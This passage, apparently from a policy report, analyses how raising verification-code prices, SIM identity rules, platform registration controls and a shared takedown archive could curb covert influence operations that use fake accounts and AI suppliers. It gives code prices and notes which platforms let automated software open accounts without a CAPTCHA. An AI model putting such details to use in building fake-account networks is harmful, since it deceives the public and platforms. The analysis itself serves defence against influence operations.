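Raising British prices to the Japanese level would add between about $18,800 and $80,500, which a client with a large budget would hardly notice. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because the codes that often fail tend to come from cheap virtual numbers. Even that is only a little over 1% of the €6 million fee Hanan asked for work on one election. Under the agreement it filed in June 2026, Clock Tower X was to receive $4.5 million a month for its work for Israel, or $80,500 in just over half a day.

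A client with $10,000 to spend would notice a price of $4.93 per verification code, and engagement sellers would have to change their business. Verifying the accounts behind 1,000 Instagram followers would cost $4,930. If those followers sold for $20, the seller would have to use each account about 250 times to break even, which would make the accounts easier to detect.

The estimate also assumes that every country with cheap verification codes acts at once. If only Britain did, the firm could buy American codes for 16 cents more each, adding about $620 to $2,670. Firms could also use their own SIM cards, buy hijacked accounts or maintain fewer accounts more carefully.

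Requiring identification for SIM cards may not raise prices much by itself. Japan and Australia, where codes cost the most, require photo ID, but Russia has also long required identification and its codes cost only eight cents. Platforms seem to have more influence. The Jerusalem Post reported that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but eight cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, thought the difference might reflect stricter vetting. In the NATO centre's survey, a finished VKontakte account cost 71.5 euro cents and an Instagram account 0.8.

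Platforms could start by blocking automated account registration, which would inconvenience few honest users. TikTok and YouTube let the NATO researchers' software open accounts without a CAPTCHA, whereas Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts immediately. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would burden users far more. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities from 2007 until 2012, when its Constitutional Court struck the rule down because it restricted anonymous speech without clearly reducing abuse.

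### Shared archives of takedown data

An archive would help investigators recognise a firm that had changed its name or AI supplier, though it would not stop the firm directly. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 report, which helped OpenAI match an operator to one it had already banned. Twitter started a public archive in 2018, releasing posts from state-linked networks it had removed, but stopped publishing them after 2021.

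Platforms' disclosures currently vary too much to compare. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that TikTok published details of covert operations, while X released no enforcement updates during their test and Meta reported removals for Facebook but not Instagram. A common archive would need the removed posts, the dates, the technical links between accounts and, where possible, records of which users saw the posts. AI companies could add summaries of operators' requests rather than full prompts, which may contain other people's personal information.

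Operators would read any public archive of removed accounts to learn how platforms had caught them. Restricting technical details to vetted researchers would reduce that risk, and the EU's Digital Services Act already gives such researchers a route to data held by the largest platforms. Privacy is the harder objection, because the archive would include messages from real people who had replied to fake accounts, and some accounts that platforms had removed by mistake. It would therefore need an appeals process for the owners of wrongly removed accounts, and rules that keep governments from using it to identify critics.
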